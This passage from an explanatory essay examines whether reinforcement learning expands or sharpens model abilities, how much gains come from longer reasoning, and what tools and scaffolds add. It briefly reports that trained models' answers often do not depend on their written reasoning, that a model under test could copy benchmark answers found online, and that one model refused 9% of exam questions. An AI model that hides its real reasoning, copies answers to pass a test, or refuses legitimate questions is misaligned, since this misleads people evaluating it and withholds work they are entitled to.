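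Cai and colleagues tried to expand coverage deliberately. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find the problems at or just beyond its limit, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to a few of them, and then applied GRPO. They repeated this three times for each of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a base model had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these but, judging by the totals, failed in 38 cases where the base models had succeeded.

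The teacher wrote only 20 to 43 solutions per round, but the gain still didn't come from RL alone. Cai and colleagues report no comparison with models that received the teacher's solutions without the RL. Some base scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five, a distilled DeepSeek model, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and 16.7% in 256 attempts, whereas DeepSeek reported 86% on single attempts. The test probably cut off the model's long answers. If so, some of the "newly solvable" problems may be ones it had learned to finish within the length limit.

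Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 slightly on average, but the results varied widely. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, pass@256 rose in seven, fell in six and stayed the same in two. It rose by 24.4 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 and fell by 18.2 points for a Llama model on an easier math test. RLVR therefore often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't always do so.

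### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The case for sharpening depends on the base model's successes at large k, and some of those may be lucky guesses. In the invented example, the base model solves problem B 2% of the time. Even if those successes are all guesses, its pass@256 is nearly 100%, and RL loses nothing of value by eliminating them.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the base model's correct answers. They read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems in GSM8K, which a model had solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. For 24 of the base model's 25 such problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning throughout. On AIME 2024 the figure was five out of six, excluding one unclear case. Guessing also can't explain the similar results in programming, where a solution has to pass a whole set of tests. So guessing doesn't account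 for the main finding, although they checked very few solutions from AIME.

In 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if another model judges its reasoning to be correct as well as its answer. By this measure, an RL-trained model stayed ahead of its base on recent AIME problems even with about a thousand attempts. This result is hard to reconcile with the hand checks, which covered few problems and looked for at least one sound solution to each. The stricter measure covers every attempt but depends on the judge model, which may grade a base model's messy writing more harshly than a trained model's cleaner solutions.

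Trained models can also reach right answers without sound reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's written reasoning short at different points and checked whether its final answer changed. If the answer stays the same when only the first few words are kept, the rest of the reasoning had little effect on it. After RLVR, the reasoning mattered less on 19 of 40 tasks. On tasks where the reasoning mattered very little after training, training the model to answer directly worked about as well.

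When an answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, the model may have worked it out internally rather than guessed. Either way, a higher score after RLVR doesn't show that the written reasoning improved. Yu and colleagues could fix most of the problem by fine-tuning on a few good examples first, or by rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that rewarding correct steps helped, raising pass@1 by 4 to 5% on their longer problems.

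### What the base model has to supply

The two sides could be reconciled if RL combines and extends skills that the base model already partly has. Qu (2026) tested this idea in *Primitives and Paths* with two simple operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit (so 9 becomes 2). Applying the first and then the second to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds.

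Qu first taught small models the two operations separately until they performed both almost perfectly. Qu then trained some versions on 100 or 300 examples that combined the two. All versions went through the same GRPO training, and Qu measured their success on new combinations before and after.

| Model | Combined examples before RL | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
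| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96% → 99% | 99% → 100% |

Without combined examples, Qwen3-1.7B learned nothing from RL even though it had mastered both operations. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, failed in the same way. So besides knowing the parts, a model has to produce a complete solution now and then for there to be something to reward.

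Gemma is less of an exception than it looks, even though it went from no successes on the test problems to about half. Qu found that before RL it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and for Gemma those few successes were enough for RL to build on. A test of 150 problems with 64 attempts each had found none, so a base model that scores zero may still be able to solve some problems of the same kind.

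The experiment supports only part of the reconciliation. Qu proposed predicting what RL will do from how often the model produces full solutions and how well it performs each separate skill. The full-solution measurement worked well, but the skill measurement was less reliable because some models almost always failed the second operation when tested on it alone, yet could still use it inside longer sequences, and RL improved them considerably. Qu acknowledges that measuring the separate skills hasn't yet been shown to improve the prediction.

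The need for complete solutions helps explain other results on combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with RL on separate math skills often scored above 69% on those skills but mostly failed problems that required two of them together. The training had never rewarded combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. It therefore recommends complete multi-step tasks for RL.

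This also explains why mid-training has become so important. On this view, it gives the model enough of a start that RL has something to reward. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a start the model needs by moving their word problems to a new setting, for example from a zoo to a school. If 0.1% or less of the pretraining data used the new setting, RL couldn't transfer the model's skills to it. With 1%, RL could transfer them even to problems with 20 operations, although the model had seen only the simplest problems in that setting.

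Zhang and colleagues also compared different splits of a fixed compute budget between mid-training and RL. On problems just beyond the pretraining range, a lot of mid-training followed by a little RL gave the best pass@1. On the hardest problems, a little mid-training followed by a lot of RL worked better, and the combination beat RL alone by 10.8%. Mid-training may also be why Qwen models have responded to RL so much better than Llama models. The paper cites evidence that Llama models catch up after mid-training on structured reasoning data. If so, some of the gains people credit to RL come from mid-training.

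### Does this carry over to frontier models?

None of these experiments used a frontier model. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the clearest evidence for expansion comes from models with 100 million. Leading companies don't release their base models, so outsiders can't measure pass@k for the base models of o3 or a current Claude. The equal-loss comparison of GPT-4o and o3 can't show whether the later training stages sharpened or expanded the model's abilities.

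Expansion may be greater at the frontier, because companies can train for much longer, on more kinds of tasks, and can add harder problems as the model improves. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 helped slightly at large k, but they didn't test whether much larger increases would let the trained model overtake its base. On the other hand, frontier base models have already been trained on a huge range of mathematics and code, so more of the usual test problems will be within their abilities. Zhang and colleagues found only sharpening on such problems.

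The distinction also becomes less meaningful as tasks get longer. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 70% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. It completes a ten-step task on 2.8% of attempts, which is often enough for RL to work, but a forty-step task only about once in 1.6 million attempts. If training on ten-step tasks raises its accuracy per step to 97%, it will complete the forty-step task 30% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, which is sharpening, yet the model can now complete a task that was practically out of reach. Real models can notice and correct some mistakes, so the numbers would be less extreme, but the effect should be similar.

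The base model could in principle already do the forty-step task, but at 5,000 tokens per attempt it would need about 8 billion tokens on average for one success, and someone would then have to find that success among more than a million failures. A base model that needs 50 attempts is more useful, but only where a verifier can pick out the right answer. Legal memos and medical questions usually have no such check, so what matters is how often the first answer is right. By that standard, an improvement from 30% to 90% within the same token budget is a gain in core reasoning, even if the base model could eventually have found the answer.

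The answer matters for forecasting. If RLVR could only make a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, the base model's pass@k would set a ceiling, and progress beyond it would require better pretraining, mid-training or distillation. In tests by Yue and colleagues, the trained models were still far below that ceiling, with pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256 for all six RL algorithms.

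## How much of the gain comes from thinking longer?

RLVR makes a model's first answer right more often, and it usually makes that answer longer. A developer pays for training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every answer. If most of the recent gain comes from longer answers, each improvement in scores also makes the models more expensive to use.

### How scores rise with reasoning tokens

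Many developers let users choose how long a model thinks, so testers can plot a model's score against the length of its output. The Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gives equal weight to office work, programming, science and general knowledge. The results below, from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, are for a model OpenAI released in September 2026.

| Effort level | Output tokens for the whole index | Score | Minutes per task |
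|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 million | 43 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 18.2 million | 52 | 6.6 |
| High | 25.6 million | 55 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 32.3 million | 55 | 9.4 |
| Max | 54.3 million | 57 | 19.2 |

Researchers often summarize such curves with a logarithm:

$$\text{score} \approx a + b\log_2 T$$

Here T is the number of tokens, a is a constant and b is the number of points gained each time T doubles. Even if the formula holds exactly, each further gain of b points takes twice as many tokens as the one before. GPT-6 Astra follows it only loosely. Its score rises by about 11 points per doubling between low and medium effort, but by only about 2 points per doubling between high and max. Several of the index's tests let the model run code, so some of those points probably come from extra tool use rather than core reasoning.

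We would expect a roughly logarithmic curve from a test whose problems vary widely in difficulty. Suppose 20 problems out of 100 take about 1,000 tokens to solve, another 20 take 10,000, and another 20 take 100,000. Each tenfold increase in length then adds 20 points. The curve is flat at very short lengths, where the model can hardly solve anything, and flattens again when the model runs out of problems it can solve. Over a wide enough range it is therefore S-shaped, and only the middle looks straight.

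### Adding parallel attempts

A system can also spend tokens on several separate attempts. If it has a verifier, only one attempt needs to be correct, so its chance of success is the pass@k described earlier. Without a verifier, it can submit the most common answer.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. A majority vote over 5 attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 25 is right 85% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 32% with 5 attempts and 15% with 25. On contest problems with many possible answers, voting can help even when the model is right less than half the time, because the wrong answers tend to be scattered. A correct answer that comes up 40% of the time will usually win if no other answer comes up more than 10%.

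Extra votes can't raise the score above the share of problems where the model's most common answer is right, whereas a system with a verifier can keep improving with more attempts. Parallel attempts can't build on each other as the steps of one long attempt can, but they can run at the same time, so the user doesn't have to wait longer. A system can also combine the two methods by running several long attempts in parallel, which multiplies the compute needed.

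Repeated attempts also give a roughly logarithmic curve, for the same reason longer attempts do. Some problems take ten tries, some a hundred and some a thousand. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that such a curve can't show whether OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was doing better than brute force. He guesses that it was, because otherwise OpenAI probably wouldn't have needed so long to develop it.

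### Ord's decomposition

Ord later proposed a way to separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer answers. His method compares a model's scores before and after training with answers of the same length, then measures how much the trained model improves when it thinks for longer. Suppose a model scores 40% before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it scores 48% with answers of the same length and 72% with answers sixteen times as long. Training accounts for 8 points of the 32-point gain, and longer thinking accounts for the other 24, or three quarters.

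For real data, Ord used Epoch AI's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He assumed that Anthropic had made 3.7 Sonnet by giving reasoning training to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each of three tests, he drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths, on a logarithmic scale. To find the gain from training when answer length is equal, he extended the line to the length of the older model's answers and measured how far the older model's score fell below it.

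| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than ten times as many on GPQA. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) concludes that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from letting models use longer reasoning productively. He thinks the improvement at a fixed length is real but too small to drive AI progress.

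Ord's assumption that the two models differ only in reinforcement learning is less of a weakness than it seems. If Anthropic also improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet in other ways, those improvements account for part of the gain at equal length, so reinforcement learning contributed even less. His straight-line extrapolation is a bigger problem, particularly on the mock AIME, where scores can't fall below zero. Ord says that an S-shaped curve gives training a larger share there, but still much less than half. However, nobody observed the newer model at the older one's length, because even without extended thinking it writes two to three times as much.

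A more basic problem is that the older model might not have gained much from extra tokens. In the invented example, suppose that making the untrained model write sixteen times as much raises its score only from 40% to 44%. If we count the extra length first, it gets credit for 4 points and training gets 28. The Shapley average gives training 18 points and length 14, which reverses the conclusion. Ord's data don't include the older model's score with longer answers. His figures are therefore better evidence about what it costs to get the improvement than about how to divide the credit for it. Without longer answers, users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have lost most of the improvement, whatever made those answers useful.

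### What reasoning training was worth in compute

A few months earlier, Epoch AI had analyzed the same two Claude models and several from OpenAI, estimating how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. It did this by fitting a separate S-shaped curve of scores against pretraining compute for each company. On GPQA Diamond, going from GPT-4o to o1 raised the score about as much as using 9 times the pretraining compute would have. Across GPQA, MATH and the mock AIME, the estimates for the Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10, and those for OpenAI's models were broadly similar. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

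These are rough estimates. OpenAI hasn't confirmed which models share a base, and o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. Each curve is based on few models, some of which may have been trained on test questions. Later models in each family also had better pretraining methods, which makes extra compute look more productive than it was, so the estimates may understate the gain from reasoning training. Like other compute-equivalent gains, these figures leave out the extra compute needed to generate longer answers, and extended thinking increased Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output by a further factor of 10 to 20.

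Epoch AI attributed about half of the Claude gain to training and half to extended thinking. Since these gains multiply, a tenfold total would mean a factor of about 3.2 for each. Ord's figures differ partly because he treated output length differently. Epoch AI measured the training half with extended thinking switched off, but even then Claude 3.7 Sonnet was writing two to three times as much as its predecessor. Ord counted the effect of that extra length as a gain from longer thinking instead of training. He also measured gains in percentage points instead of multiples of compute, so the shares wouldn't match exactly even if both analyses treated length in the same way.

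The tenfold figure may not apply far beyond the three tests, whose answers are all easy to check. Reasoning models did better on about 90% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs to compare, usually by more than 5 points. They gained little on creative writing or on guessing a photograph's location.

### Do falling costs refute the claim?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004 a question. The cost of reaching a score falls fastest when the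 score is new, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. If progress depended on ever-longer answers, one might expect good answers to become more expensive instead.

The invented example shows how both findings can be true. When the trained model comes out, its 72% score takes sixteen times as many tokens as the earlier 40% score did. If the cost of reaching 72% then falls 13-fold in a year, it will be only about 1.2 times what 40% used to cost. But the extra length still accounted for 24 of the 32 points gained when the model came out. Falling costs therefore undermine the worry that longer thinking will always be expensive, but they don't change Ord's account of where the gain came from.

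The cost of reaching a given score can fall because tokens become cheaper, because a smaller model can reach that score, or because a model needs less reasoning to reach it. Only the last directly shows improvement at a fixed reasoning length.

A price cut, by contrast, needs no technical progress. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, about a month after announcing the model (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*). That was almost exactly 18 months after the start of Roodman and Bye's GPQA comparison, so this cut may account for a factor of five in their 725-fold fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes only about 3-fold of that to better algorithms.

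A comparison from November 2026 is even harder to interpret. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's ordinary input and output tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's. Its cached input (text the system has already processed) costs a tenth as much, according to the price list in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, which still applies. If cached input made up half of Astra's bill, Sol would cost 15% as much while using the same number of tokens, so lower prices could explain the entire saving. Sol is probably a smaller model, which would be progress, but the comparison isn't evidence that it thinks less.

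Customers may also use the savings to buy longer answers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Zhu's results probably differ from Roodman and Bye's partly because they tracked the cheapest model for each score, while Zhu's index covers more than 3,000 models. Zhu's figures also depend on which benchmarks are included. Leaving out those that models may have seen in training changed the annual rate by 0.49 log points.

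Higher token use per task can also mean that the tasks have become larger. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a system doing four hours of human work instead of one can be expected to use about four times as many tokens. Its cost relative to a person's wages hasn't changed, so the same kind of progress could continue without AI becoming uneconomic. On this view, inference scaling means raising the cost of AI as a share of the human cost. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on inference scaling in this sense, but it illustrates the argument with invented data. The objection applies to Ord's broader conclusion that future progress will rely more on inference, but not to his three tests, where both models answered the same questions.

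### Do newer models gain at equal length?

The most direct evidence would be curves showing how each successive model's score changes with the number of tokens it uses. Artificial Analysis's 2026 results allow a rough comparison, but its scores from before late October come from an older version of the index. GPT-6 Astra scores 53 on that version and 57 on the newer one.

On that version, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 47 at maximum effort, while Astra scores 50 at medium effort, 46 at low and 45 with reasoning switched off. Artificial Analysis counted 12 million output tokens for the run without reasoning, a fifth of what Astra uses at maximum effort. Even without reasoning, Astra therefore came within two points of its predecessor at maximum effort.

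Astra's 6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort didn't come from longer answers either. Astra's token prices were 2.5 times Sol's, but it cost only about 1.6 times as much per task, so it must have used roughly a third fewer tokens (weighted by price). Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 8 points to Astra's score, so the improvement from one model to the next was nearly as large as the whole benefit of thinking.

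But this 6-point gain includes the effects of everything OpenAI changed between the two models, so it isn't what Ord measured. Pretraining was improving quickly in 2026, and Astra's higher price suggests a larger model that uses more computation per token. The extra points did come with higher spending on every answer.

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Sol are a closer match. OpenAI released them a week apart at the same input and output prices, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they share a base. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that the newer model scores 4 points higher and uses 10 to 30% more output tokens. Between no reasoning and maximum effort, Astra's score rises by an average of 3.4 points each time its output tokens double. At that rate, the extra tokens would account for 0.5 to 1.3 points, so at least two thirds of the gain would remain at equal length,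 nearly the reverse of Ord's proportions.

The timing of the comparisons may explain the difference. Ord compared Claude models released before and after a one-time switch from short answers to long ones. Both Sol models already reasoned at length, so they had less to gain from writing more. The pattern seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the current index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new models get better results from fewer output tokens, but OpenAI hasn't published token counts for each effort level, so outsiders can't plot the two curves.

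Some developers still rely heavily on long outputs. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored within 2 points of the company's more expensive Opus 5.5, but it used more output tokens per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had tested.

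## What do tools and the software around a model add?

A model that thinks longer still works from what it learned in training, and each extra step can introduce a mistake. Tools can help with both problems. But developers often add a tool along with more training, more tokens or a new scaffold, so a higher score with tools doesn't show how much the tool itself contributed.

### Three ways a tool can help

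A search engine can supply information that the model lacks. Suppose a question depends on a ten-digit catalog number in a museum's database. A model that never learned the number has a one-in-ten-billion chance of guessing it, and more reasoning doesn't improve those odds, but a single search may return it.

A code interpreter can perform exactly the calculations that a model would do unreliably in text. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) describes a geometry problem about polygons with m sides of one length and n sides of another. The problem asks how many pairs of m and n up to 100 allow such a polygon to fit inside a particular circle. The paper's model derived an equation for checking any one pair, then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs and returned a count of 940. If the model had tested each pair in text with 99.9% accuracy, it would have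 got all 10,000 right only about once in 22,000 tries.

Tools also let a model check its work and correct it. In another of Lin and Xu's examples, the model had to find the largest constant that satisfies a condition on the roots of certain polynomials. It guessed √3 from a simple case, then used code to compute the roots in several others. None contradicted the guess, so it looked for an algebraic proof. Programming agents do something similar when they run a test, read the error message and edit the code. Proof checkers serve the same purpose in formal mathematics.

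### Do tools enlarge the set of solvable problems?

Lin and Xu accept the view that text-only reinforcement learning can't take a model far beyond what its base could already produce, and argue that tools can. One of their two theorems concerns a model's "empirical support", the set of responses it produces with at least some minimum probability ε. According to the theorem, for some problems a model with a tool has a strictly larger empirical support than the same model without one.

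The proof uses a problem whose solution includes the output of a random oracle, an idealized function that assigns each input a random but fixed string of m bits. A model that has the oracle as a tool can look the string up, while a text-only model has to guess it. If p is the probability of a correct solution with the tool and q is the probability of the same solution without it, then

$$q = p \cdot 2^{-m}$$

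With m = 20 and p = 0.5, the text-only model succeeds about once in two million attempts.

That half of the proof is sound, though it amounts to saying that a model can't guess information available only through the tool. The other half, which claims that adding a tool loses nothing, has a gap. Lin and Xu point out that the model can always choose not to use the tool. This keeps every text solution's probability above zero, but not necessarily above ε. Suppose ε is 1% and a model finds a text solution in 1.2% of its attempts. If it starts writing code in half of its attempts, that solution's probability may drop to 0.6%, which is below ε and therefore outside the set.

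The other theorem matters more in practice because it deals with token budgets. For any budget, some problem is large enough that the program fits but the written-out steps don't. A loop takes a few dozen tokens to write however many times it runs, while writing out every step in words takes more tokens as the problem grows. At 50 tokens per pair, checking the 10,000 polygons in text would take 500,000 tokens, about 30 times the limit in Lin and Xu's experiments.

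This argument assumes that the program's length, input and output don't grow with the problem. One line of code can solve 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, but the million coefficients would have to be in a file already, because they won't fit in most prompts. The argument also leaves out the program's running time. Under it, a strategy counts as available if the model has any chance of producing it, even one in a trillion.

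More importantly, the theorem compares strategies, not problems. A text-only model can't try all 17,290 values in the contest question about 1,729, but it can solve it in a few hundred tokens by finding the repeating cycle. Tools make a new problem solvable only when no short argument exists or the model can't find one.

Lin and Xu gave Qwen3-8B a Python interpreter and trained it with reinforcement learning on 10,000 math problems. They then compared its pass@k with that of the ordinary Qwen3-8B working in text on Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard competition problems. Both models could write up to 16,384 tokens.

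| Test | Text, 1 attempt | Code, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Code, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The model with code stayed ahead of the text model at every number of attempts, whereas the text-only models that Yue and colleagues tested fell behind their base models. At 256 attempts, the gaps on AIME were only two and three problems, so Omni-MATH is better evidence. On Omni-MATH, the model with code solved about 79 problems that the text model never solved, and missed about 9 that the text model solved. Lin and Xu also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem suited computation. Even on the least suitable problems, the model with code led by about 9 points at 256 attempts.

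But only the model with code had received the extra reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of code. Lin and Xu also trained a text-only version, but their pass@k comparison doesn't include it. Training alone might explain a good part of the gap. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR raised the pass@256 of the same model, Qwen3-8B, by 24.4 points on AIME 2025.

Results from another group suggest that the interpreter adds little until the model can use it well. In *PRUNETIR*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a Python interpreter without further training. It scored 62.1% on AIME 2024 and 51.9% on AIME 2025, almost exactly the same as Lin and Xu's text-only model. The two groups used different sampling settings, so the match may be partly luck.

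Failed tool calls seem to be one reason. The model averaged 2.0 failed calls on the AIME 2024 problems it got right and 14.6 on those it got wrong. Harder problems probably cause both failed calls and wrong answers, so this difference alone doesn't show that the failures did harm. Zhang and colleagues changed how the scaffold handles failed calls. Once the model fixes an error, the scaffold deletes the failed attempts from its context. If the model can't fix the error in two more turns, the scaffold returns to the point before the error and has the model try again. After two such restarts, it prompts the model to work without the tool for a while.

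These changes raised the scores to 72.7% and 60.9% without any training. The average number of tool calls on AIME 2024 fell from 7.7 to 4.2, so the gain didn't come from calling the tool more often. More frequent use may not help. When Lin and Xu rewarded their model for turning to code earlier, it went from 1.3 to 3.3 rounds of code per AIME 2025 problem, but its accuracy didn't change.

### Problems solved with tools but not because of them

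An agent that calls a tool and then answers correctly might have answered correctly without it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked what a glove in a street-food photo was made of. The agent wrote Python code that displayed the photo without enlarging or cropping it, then answered. A model without tools got the question right on its first try.

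To find out how common this is, they studied two open multimodal agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, which write code to edit images or do calculations. They tested each agent as released on photographs, text recognition, charts and visual mathematics, then tested it again with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a comparison model that takes images as input but was never taught to call tools. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used data from the same pool as DeepEyesV2's, with the tool calls rewritten as ordinary reasoning.

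At least one of the two alternatives without tools also solved 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools. For Thyme the figure was 96.0%. These percentages may somewhat understate how useful tools are, because a problem counts as solvable without tools if either alternative gets it right. They may also overstate it, because an agent's answers vary between runs, so even a second run with tools would miss some of the problems it solved the first time.

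It is more informative to compare how many answers the tools corrected with how many they spoiled. The table compares each agent's answers with and without tools, covering only the problems on which the agent called a tool.

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right both with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong both with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
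| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

For DeepEyesV2, the gains and losses cancel out almost exactly. Thyme's overall figures are much less useful for judging tools, because it called a tool on only 804 problems, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2. If both agents were given the same problems, Thyme worked without tools on more than 97% of them, so forbidding tools could hardly have changed its results.

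Thyme did benefit from tools on mathematics. Of the 123 math problems where it called a tool, it solved about 27 only with tools and about 4 only without them. One would expect code to help with exact calculation, but Guo and colleagues warn against relying on such a small group of problems.

Removing DeepEyesV2's tools had mixed effects, although an agent trained with tools should be at a disadvantage without them. Its score fell from 52.2% to 48.6% on MathVerse and from 88.1% to 83.3% on ChartQA, but rose from 37.8% to 43.1% on WeMath. It wrote an average of 445 tokens per problem with tools and 413 without.

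Guo and colleagues then tested which part of a tool call mattered by deleting either the code that the agent had written or its result. DeepEyesV2 scored 48.0% on MathVerse with only the code, 40.2% with only the result and 52.2% with both. Having the code in its context apparently helped the model more than having the result, perhaps because the code works as a kind of written reasoning. Thyme's answers, by contrast, changed least when it kept only the result.

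A larger model also judged what each tool call contributed, and 40% of its judgments were checked by hand. On text recognition, 63.6% of DeepEyesV2's calls only confirmed what the agent had already concluded. Even when a call supplied new and correct information, the agent could solve the problem without tools in 59.7% of cases, and the remaining 40.3% look like real gains.

These agents are small, and most of the test questions don't need a tool. A search agent asked about last week's news would surely do worse without its search tool. Still, the study shows that a score obtained with tools isn't enough to establish that the tools improved it.

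### Frontier models with and without tools

Developers sometimes publish scores both with and without tools for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from many disciplines. The scores below all come from developers, some through other publications. The web summary *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview with and without tools, and Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* gives Anthropic's result for Fable 5 without tools. The highest score is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the rest are from OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, which lists only scores with tools.

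| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.0% | 63.8% | 4.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 65.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% | – |

From Mythos Preview to Fable 5, the score rose 2.2 points without tools and fell 0.9 points with them. Someone who saw only the scores with tools would miss the improvement. But both changes are small, and Fable 5's two scores are from different tables, so they may not come from matching runs.

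Fable 5's safeguards also complicate the comparison. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in a test by Artificial Analysis, the model refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%. If the testers counted refusals as wrong, it answered about 58% of the remaining questions correctly, close to Anthropic's result without tools.

The 7.9-point difference between the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of tools either, because some of it may come from longer thinking. With tools, Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code, but it could also work through up to three million tokens, with the scaffold shortening its context every 50,000. The model could also find the exam's answers online, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript, and marked confirmed cases of copying as wrong.

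We can't tell how much of the 9.2-point rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 came from the model and how much from its tools unless we have scores for both versions with and without tools. Public rankings often make such comparisons harder. For example, the *Humanity's Last Exam* page on There's AI For That lists Claude Opus 4.7's score without stating the test conditions. A ranking is more reliable when a single tester applies one procedure, as Artificial Analysis does on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam, where it ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2.

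Tools make a much bigger difference on some other tests. GDP.pdf has 100 prompts about real-world PDF documents. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 passed 29.8% under the standard conditions, 72.7% with an internal harness and 87.6% with Python tools. The answers depend on details that software can extract from the documents more reliably than the model can read them from a page. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model more often lacks knowledge or an argument that no search result contains.

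Models in a comparison can also run in different harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that places agents in unfamiliar environments, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran Astra in its own harness, with two settings changed to better match real use, and that the changes don't specifically target this test. The two changes probably don't explain the 70-point gap, but OpenAI gives no score for Astra without them.

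### How much depends on the scaffold

In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues tried to measure how much scaffolds matter across many models and tasks. They used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents. The data covers 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, on tests of programming, scientific work, web browsing and customer service. HAL typically runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one built for the test.

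In the strongest cases, a specialist scaffold matched the accuracy of the general one at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues equate this with roughly two years of progress in models, assuming that prices fall tenfold a year. Most of the specialist scaffolds raised accuracy, but some only by using many more tokens.

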